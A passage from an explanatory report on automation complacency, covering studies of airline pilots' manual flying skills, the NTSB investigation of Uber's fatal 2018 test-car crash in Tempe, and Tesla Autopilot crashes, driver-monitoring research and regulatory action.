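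Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were, remembering what came next and diagnosing faults. Only one completed the navigation test without making any of the errors the experimenters counted.

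Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that found the same division. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight declined significantly.

"Mostly intact" slightly overstates how well the pilots flew by hand. When they missed an altitude during arrival, they missed it by more than 700 feet on average. During the busiest phase, after abandoning an approach, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. They had rated their own skills highly.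 The two studies may differ mainly in what they counted as a failure, since Casner and colleagues would not have counted a 200-foot deviation from an altitude as an error.

Casner and colleagues found that during arrival, pilots who steered by hand but left the autothrottle on missed 11 of 48 speed assignments, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying. The difference was not statistically significant, but they thought it might reflect a poor understanding of how the autothrottle behaves without the autopilot. The trainee on Flight 214 also had the autopilot off and thought the autothrottle was still working.

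The airspeed fault was like the one on Flight 447. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but half of them went on to trigger between 4 and 13 warnings before they solved the problem. In the altimeter test, 11 pilots compared the faulty instrument with others in the cockpit, yet at least seven of them also strayed from their altitude. Either checking the right instrument was not always enough to prevent this, or they checked it too late.

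Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the automation flying, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow the flight closely while the automation works keep their mental skills in practice. Alternatively, people who are easily distracted may navigate badly whatever the automation does.

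The study has other limits. The copilot was told not to point out mistakes, though a real copilot would, and most of the pilots had never flown to the airport. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the decline is an inference. That inference is reasonable for navigation, because all 16 said they had trained thoroughly with radio beacons and none still practised using them.

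### Recent practice and total experience

In *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (2010), Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues studied whether recent flying affects how well pilots handle an aircraft. Casner and colleagues describe the earlier results as showing some rustiness but few errors serious enough to matter in operation. This is a milder loss of skill than many people feared, though rustiness could matter more in an emergency.

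Long-haul pilots are useful to study because they make only a few flights a month and the autopilot flies most of each one. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor of the pilots' precision than total hours, hours on that type of aircraft or time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend giving long-haul crews extra training, or letting them alternate between long-haul and short-haul flights so that they land more often.

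*Stirring the Pot*, which compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets, also found a link between recent practice and fine control, especially among long-haul pilots. Pilots who mostly moved the sidestick in one direction at a time stayed closer to the ideal path.

These results give airlines a reason not to assume that a captain with 10,000 hours can land without automation. Few of those hours may have involved flying by hand, and fewer still may be recent. However, both studies compared pilots who already had different jobs, and long-haul pilots may also be more tired or differ in age. The comparison therefore cannot show how much a given amount of extra practice would improve their manual flying.

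### Rules and airline policies

Before the crash, Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible. Its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet, which left only about a minute of hand flying per landing. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to provide more manual flying both in training and on ordinary flights. The airline had already promised more simulator time for landings without automated guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014). That promise covered training but not ordinary flights.

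In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also issued a safety notice on manual flight and changed its training rules to include more manoeuvres flown by hand. Its main guidance now is *Flightpath Management* (2022), which was still active in October 2025. According to the FAA, it covers hand flying, managing automated systems, monitoring and energy management (controlling an aircraft's height and speed together). The guidance is broader than a call for more hand flying and includes the skills that failed at San Francisco.

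The guidance recommends practices to airlines but does not require them. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reported that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying, and AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* described it as not prescriptive. The United States also presented the draft to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, but that did not make it an international standard (ICAO, *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*).

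Airlines and their pilots therefore have a good deal of freedom. Many airlines let pilots switch off some automation for practice, according to Casner and colleagues, and 11 of the 16 pilots they studied at least sometimes flew without the autopilot. But most kept the flight director on, so they were following its guidance and probably not practising their instrument scan. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive policies and too much reliance on simulators among the causes of declining skill. It also lists pilots' fear that software monitoring their flight data will flag any deviation, which gives them a good reason to leave the autopilot on.

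We don't yet have strong evidence on how much pilots would benefit from more practice. The studies of recent flying suggest that it improves control of the aircraft, the skill that seems to last best even without practice. Practice in diagnosing faults looks less promising in its present form. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better when instruments failed, perhaps because the airlines used the same few faults each time.

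An airline could test this by randomly assigning some pilots to fly a set number of approaches each month without the autopilot or flight director, and others to follow and cross-check the automation more actively. Both groups would take simulator tests of control, navigation and fault diagnosis before and after. The second group matters because hand flying may not exercise the skills that fade fastest. Pilots in the 747 simulator made more speed and altitude errors by hand than with the autopilot, so it would make sense to start practising on ordinary flights in good weather and light traffic.

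### Small aircraft and air traffic control

Private pilots face a similar problem, according to the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American group concerned with small aircraft. The committee identifies automation as a contributing factor in accidents where a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, according to AVweb's summary of its safety briefing. An autopilot that holds the altitude can hide a build-up of ice or a fuel imbalance, much as one hid a failing engine from the 747 pilot in Kaber and Endsley's example. Some autopilots in small aircraft also don't account for the terrain ahead.

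The committee recommends regular hand flying and knowing how to disconnect the autopilot quickly. It estimates about 40 such accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal, but that total includes accidents with other causes, such as flying into cloud without following instrument rules. The committee also says that technology showing pilots where they are has helped reduce these accidents, so a pilot who switched everything off to stay in practice could be less safe.

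Air traffic controllers also increasingly supervise automated systems. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa and several other countries for her doctorate. She reported in allAfrica in August 2026 that the findings included complacency, overreliance on automation and declining manual skills. When the automation failed, the controllers' workload rose, and some may no longer have had the experience to manage traffic without it.

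Hendrikse relies on what controllers said about their work, and nobody tested their skills. The pilots in *Diminishing Skills?* overestimated their own skills, so self-reports are a poor substitute for a test. Hendrikse also cites a 69 per cent rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–22 over the previous year. This is weak evidence of a link with automated air traffic control, because general aviation accidents have many other causes and flying was probably recovering from the pandemic. A test like Casner and colleagues', but with controllers handling simulated traffic after their tools failed, would be much better evidence.

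## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

The pilots of Flight 214 were busy in their last two minutes, but the operator of a self-driving test car may have almost nothing to do for hours except watch the road in case the software makes a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car from the driver's seat, looked up about a second before the impact. Unlike most accident reports, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes an analysis of video showing where the supervisor was looking.

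### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was.

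Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly and never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | The software changes her class to "other" and predicts that she will stay still. |
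| 4.2 | It changes her class to vehicle, at first predicting that she will stay still and then that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Her class switches several times between vehicle and "other". |
| 2.6 | It changes her class to bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It changes her class to "other". She is now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her. |
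| 1.2 | It changes her class to bicycle and predicts a collision. A one-second pause before any emergency braking begins. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. An alert sounds and the software starts to slow the car gently. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside marked crossings. Yet the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it.

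Uber relied on the operator in emergencies too. If the software calculated that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it waited one second before acting and did not alert the operator during that second. Uber added this pause because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. After the pause, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, so Vasquez got her alert a fifth of a second before impact.

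The pause probably made less difference than it seems. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how she walked. The car avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham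 Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

### Where the operator was looking

Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the software had driven without interruption for the last 19. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

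She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data show that she was not. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. Her phone was outside the camera's view, but the NTSB concluded that she was looking at it.

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much better than the video suggests. A police officer driving slowly towards a colleague in dark clothes like Herzberg's saw the colleague from 637 feet away, although the officer was looking for her.

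The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The 1.9-second limit looks cautious, because the car was still nearly 120 feet away at that point and needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph at the deceleration police measured for that road.

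### A job that consisted of watching

Uber designed the software to drive without human help on mapped routes, which would make it Level 4. During testing, however, the operator had to watch the road, as a Level 2 driver does, and keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had supervised it 73 times. Each uneventful lap gave an operator a little more reason to expect another. The ten-year crash record for the stretch where Herzberg died listed no injured pedestrians.

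In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose only task was monitoring did it well for half an hour. Vasquez's employer gave her no competing task in the last 19 minutes, as she had nothing to enter on the tablet, but she apparently had one of her own. The experiments also don't show that people will monitor as well when they are alone in a car on a familiar route, with a phone within reach and little chance that anyone will check on them.

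When Vasquez started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. That autumn Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

The NTSB regarded the second person as an extra lookout and as a reminder to the operator to do her job. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, which gives some reason to doubt the value of an extra lookout. The reminder may matter more, because an operator is unlikely to watch television beside a colleague whose job is to note what goes wrong.

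Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. With so few checks, Uber could not know how many others were doing the same. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

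The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It had better grounds than investigators usually have, because it knew how often she looked away and could compare that with a clear requirement to keep watching. This answers part of Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that investigators infer complacency from the accident itself. But the recording covers only one drive, so it cannot show whether successful laps made her less careful or whether she had watched television at work from the start.

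Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, was certain that the 73 trips explained her behaviour. In a separate statement, he also accused Uber of complacency for removing the second person when the tests seemed to be going well.

### The investigation and the prosecution

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

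Two further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. An order the governor had signed that month required companies to submit a written statement about safety only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Like Uber, the state relied on the operator, but it did not ask how Uber would keep her attentive. More than a year and a half after the crash, Arizona had not changed its requirements.

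The NTSB does not determine legal liability. In the separate criminal case, prosecutors did not charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. That charge carried at least a year in prison. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15.

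### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, argues that a human operator with only limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

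One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. News reports emphasised the pilots' confusion and mentioned the known problem with the speed sensors only later in the story. She also points to an American rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. The rule has not changed for decades, although automation has taken over much of the control in that time. She adds that people who blame "human error" usually mean the operator's error, not the designer's.

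Elish expects this mostly right after a well-publicised accident. She contrasts such accidents with those involving the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about those accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the operators largely escaped blame. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB's first account of the software's failures came two months later.

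The timing explains the early headlines better than it explains the decision to charge Vasquez, which prosecutors made after the NTSB had published its full report on Uber's failings.

There is also a strong case for holding her responsible. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, she did not have to interpret conflicting instruments. She had a clear view of the road, and the car would have returned control to her as soon as she touched the brake. She had completed at least three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. Streaming a programme is a choice, unlike the lapses in attention that can happen when someone is tired or bored. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way.

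Punishment might also deter other operators, but only if they expect to be caught. Uber already dismissed operators for using phones, but at least 18 used them anyway.

Vasquez had full control over the car, but she did not decide to work alone, to turn off the Volvo's emergency braking or to leave the video unwatched. It seems fair to hold her responsible for looking away, and Uber responsible for a test in which one person's looking away was enough to kill someone, but only Vasquez was convicted.

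The NTSB published glance figures only for Vasquez. Video of other operators on the same loop would help show how much of the fault lay in the job. If most of them looked away nearly as often, replacing her would have done little good.

### Supervising test cars in late 2026

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a speed limit of 25 mph. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also wrote a fatigue policy and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. According to the NTSB, all six companies testing in Pennsylvania in 2019 used two-person crews, but that count does not cover practice in 2026.

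Several companies have since taken the supervisor out of the car. The technology company Nuro, the carmaker Lucid and Uber began testing a robotaxi with an operator on board in December 2025, according to De Boer's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*. Miles (2026) reported in *Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans* that by 24 November 2026 they were testing it in California with nobody in the driver's seat. Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, according to InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work*.

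Tesla first put its safety monitors in the front passenger seat, where they could not reach the pedals. In September 2025, Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary* relayed a report that the company had moved them to the driver's seat, allegedly because its robotaxis had started using highways. Tesla later ran some rides in Austin with no monitor on board. Another car seems to have followed the robotaxi on at least one of these rides, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose.

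These changes mean that nobody has to watch from inside the car, though some companies keep staff who can assist remotely. Test drivers still supervise other vehicles. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries among these drivers from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025. Zoox drivers said that their test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026 when the software wrongly detected something in the road. Uber's one-second pause was meant to prevent this kind of false alarm. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says the injury figures are incomplete because the workplace-safety regulator requires companies to report only some injuries.

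Public data on test drivers' attention are much scarcer. California requires companies to report each year how often the operator or the software switched off automated driving. These reports omit the times an operator should have taken over but didn't. Companies that track operators' eyes with cameras could publish how much of each hour operators spend looking away from the road, and whether that rises during a shift or falls when a second person is in the car.

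## Tesla Autopilot and drivers who stop watching

Vasquez was a trained employee, but Tesla sells its driver-assistance software to ordinary owners, who have no such training and are monitored only by the car. Autopilot is a Level 2 system because it combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. For years, Tesla's cars checked whether drivers were watching the road mainly by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel.

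### What steering-wheel torque measures

Autopilot used a sensor to detect the slight turning force, or torque, that a hand usually puts on a steering wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how the system worked in a 2015 Tesla. At speeds above 45 mph, a warning appeared on the instrument panel if the sensor had detected no torque for one to five minutes. A chime followed, then a louder one, and finally the car slowed to a stop in its lane. At lower speeds the car gave no warning unless it was on certain curves. The driver could restart the sequence as often as he liked by touching the wheel.

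Steering-wheel torque is an imperfect measure of attention. The sensor misses a driver who has one hand on the wheel and her eyes on a phone. It may also give a false alarm when a driver is watching the road with her hand resting lightly on the wheel, because, as Tesla told investigators for the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a light touch doesn't always register. In the car that report describes, using the turn signal or changing the cruise speed also reset the timer.

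The time limits were also too long to prevent most crashes. Tesla shortened them several times, and by 2020 the first warning came after 60 seconds without torque at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. A car at 90 mph covers a quarter of a mile in those 10 seconds. European rules required a warning after 15 seconds at most. But NHTSA had found that most crashes leave a driver less than three seconds to see the danger and react. Timers this long can catch a driver who has stopped watching altogether, but they will usually miss one who looks away just as a danger appears. A limit of two or three seconds would catch more of these lapses, but it would also give many more warnings to drivers who were paying attention.

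### Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach

Three American drivers died between 2016 and 2019 in crashes that the NTSB investigated, and none of them braked or steered away.

| | Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car hit | Side of a lorry crossing the road | Damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier | Side of a lorry crossing the road |
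| Speed at impact | 74 mph | 71 mph | 69 mph |
| Autosteer on without a break for | About 6 minutes | About 19 minutes | About 10 seconds |
| Time to notice the danger | Up to 10.4 seconds | About 6 seconds | Less than 10 seconds |
| What the driver was doing | Unknown | Probably playing a game on his phone | Unknown |

At Williston, a lorry turned left across the path of a Model S. The car's data contain no sign that it detected the lorry. The car's emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and none of the companies that NHTSA asked had designed their systems to brake for crossing traffic.

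The NTSB calculated the 10.4 seconds from how far the two drivers could see along the road. According to measurements presented by NHTSA (2018), a driver in the Tesla's position could see the whole lorry from 961 feet away, or about 9 seconds at 74 mph. But the lorry was not a danger until it began to turn, and a witness saw the Tesla come over the crest of the road before then. The driver therefore had less time to respond than these figures, though probably still enough. If he took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, he would have needed about 420 feet to stop, so he could have stopped in time if he had noticed the lorry turning four seconds before impact.

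Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the driver's 41-minute trip, and the sensor detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed the first warning seven times and went on to the first chime six times. He always touched the wheel before the second chime. He responded to the warnings as Tesla had intended, but he still didn't see the lorry.

The NTSB attributed the driver's inattention to relying too much on the automation. It found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, but his phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for investigators to be sure. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection has some merit here, because nobody recorded where he was looking. Investigators knew only that he had hardly touched the wheel and had not reacted to the lorry.

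Investigators learned much more about the driver at Mountain View, an Apple software engineer on his way to work in a Model X. His car was following another on a motorway when it steered left out of its lane, 5.9 seconds before it hit a crash cushion. It entered the paved triangle between the main road and an exit, where the painted lines were worn. Two seconds later it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph the driver had set. Its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to recognise a crash cushion, and neither activated.

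Logs recovered from the driver's phone show that a strategy game was the active application when the car crashed, and his data use matched online play. The logs also show him playing between 9 and 10 every morning that week, when he was driving to work, although his wife told investigators he never played while driving. The logs can't show whether he was holding the phone in the last few seconds before the crash.

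The car gave him no warnings in the last 15 minutes. Over the whole trip, the sensor detected his hands for about 66 per cent of the time that Autopilot was on, compared with about 1 per cent at Williston. He was far more attentive by this measure, but steering torque is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking.

He also knew about the fault that killed him. Family and a friend said he had complained that Autopilot steered towards this barrier, and four days before the crash he texted the friend that it had nearly made him hit it again. The car's data show two probable instances, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds. So telling drivers about a system's limits is not enough to keep them watching, even when the warning is about a particular exit on a particular road. Perhaps the mornings when nothing happened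 reassured him. The NTSB found only those two events in 15 days of data, though it examined just one hour of each morning.

The driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had flattened 11 days earlier. The NTSB listed the state's failure to repair it as one of the causes of his injuries.

In the Delray Beach crash, which resembled the one in Williston, a Model 3 passed under a lorry that had pulled out in front of it. The driver had switched Autopilot on only about 10 seconds before impact, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for just under the last 8 seconds. That was too short to trigger a warning under any time limit Tesla had used, or under the European one. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*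 reports that neither the driver nor Autopilot braked.

Ten seconds of automated driving is also too short for a supervisor to become bored or lose vigilance. If the driver was complacent, he must have brought the habit from earlier trips. He may equally have switched Autopilot on because he wanted to do something else, which would reverse the usual account, in which automation leads to distraction.

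Both Florida roads had crossing traffic. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for roads with entry and exit ramps, but drivers could switch it on wherever it detected lane markings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and to find a better way of sensing whether drivers were engaged. By 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not officially responded to the request about driver engagement. Restricting Autopilot by road type would have kept it off in both Florida crashes, however inattentive the drivers were, but not in the Mountain View crash, which happened on a motorway, the type of road Tesla intended it for.

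### What drivers do on ordinary trips

Investigators study drivers only after a crash, so their reports can't show whether these men were unusual. Researchers have filmed volunteers on everyday journeys to find out.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared where drivers looked just before and just after switching off Autopilot on a motorway, using 290 cases in which there was no emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and more of those glances had nothing to do with driving. Glances down or towards the centre screen were the most common, and 22 per cent of them lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between.

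This design has the advantage of comparing the same driver on nearly the same stretch of road. But a driver who is about to take over, or has just done so, may look around differently from one in the middle of a long period of automated driving. The study probably understates inattention if drivers look up before taking over.

Drivers' habits also change as they gain experience with a system. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 people for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo whose Pilot Assist both steered and controlled speed. At first they behaved much as they did when driving manually. By the end of the month they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or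 taking both hands off the wheel. They were 12 times as likely to have both hands off as when they drove without assistance.

In 2024 the Institute reported on a similar trial with Tesla's Autopilot, led by its researcher Alexandra Mueller. Fourteen people who were new to Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. About half of the warnings were false alarms, given when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not applying enough torque. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. With practice they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the warnings, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. They seem to have learned to do just enough to stop the warnings, much as the driver at Williston had.

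These studies used small groups of volunteers who knew that cameras were recording them, which would tend to make them more careful than usual. The studies also don't measure crashes. In manual driving, researchers have associated glances away from the road of more than two seconds with roughly double the risk of a crash or near-crash. The same glance may be less dangerous when the car is keeping its lane and following distance, and more dangerous when the car meets something it can't detect. A few dozen drivers would have too few crashes in a month to show which effect is larger.

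### The recall and the investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. After the Williston crash, it tested the car's emergency braking and found no defect, but reserved the right to act later. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, called this approach "misguided" in 2020 because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to examine how drivers could be expected to misuse Autopilot, since a system can work as designed and still encourage people to stop watching.

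NHTSA opened a broader investigation in 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The NTSB investigated one such crash, in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle towards a fire engine parked across the lane. The vehicle ahead changed lanes, and the Tesla, with nothing moving in front of it, accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. Its collision warning came half a second before impact.

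In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It sent the cars a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver used Autosteer away from motorways and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not confine Autosteer to motorways, although the NTSB had asked for this.

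When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it published an analysis that gives a better idea than the three fatal crashes of how much time drivers had to react. Investigators had enough detail on 109 collisions with something in front of the car to estimate how long the hazard was visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least 5 seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least 10 seconds before. Most of the drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. The figures leave out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash, so they can't show how often Autopilot drivers look away for five seconds.

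NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. The same day, it opened a recall query, a further inquiry into whether the update had worked, because Teslas that had received it were still crashing. It also questioned why owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse some of it.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable system. It can make turns, respond to traffic lights and follow a route through a city, but it is still Level 2. NHTSA has opened two inquiries into it that concern errors a driver is supposed to catch:

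| Opened | Subject | Cars | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Driving in poor visibility | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | 4 crashes, later 9 |
| October 2025 | Breaking traffic laws, such as running red lights | 2.88 million | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured |

Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency report, is the source of the figures for the second inquiry and the original figures for the first. It says that in six of the reports a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, NHTSA upgraded the visibility inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when glare or dust has blinded its cameras and whether it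 warns the driver properly. Even a watchful driver may not know that the cameras' view is worse than her own.

Individual crashes since then are harder to interpret. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian motorway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends stresses that nobody has confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on, and a driver facing prosecution has a reason to blame the software. NHTSA is also investigating a crash in June 2026 in which a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA had by then opened nearly 50 such special investigations into Teslas since 2016.

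If the driver in California was asleep with FSD running, torque sensing may not have been what failed. Tesla began monitoring drivers with a camera inside the car in 2021. In 2024 it changed FSD so that drivers no longer had to keep applying torque while the camera showed them watching the road. This removes the false alarms that occur when drivers hold the wheel lightly, and it measures something closer to attention. Cameras also have weaknesses, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) called for American standards for them.

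Tesla has also become more permissive about phone use. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on X that the latest version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every American state bans texting while driving, and using FSD does not exempt a driver. The policy also conflicts with the laboratory evidence on competing tasks, because letting drivers text in light traffic gives them a second task when the software seems least likely to need help.

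### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

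Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had led them to expect too much of it. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal.

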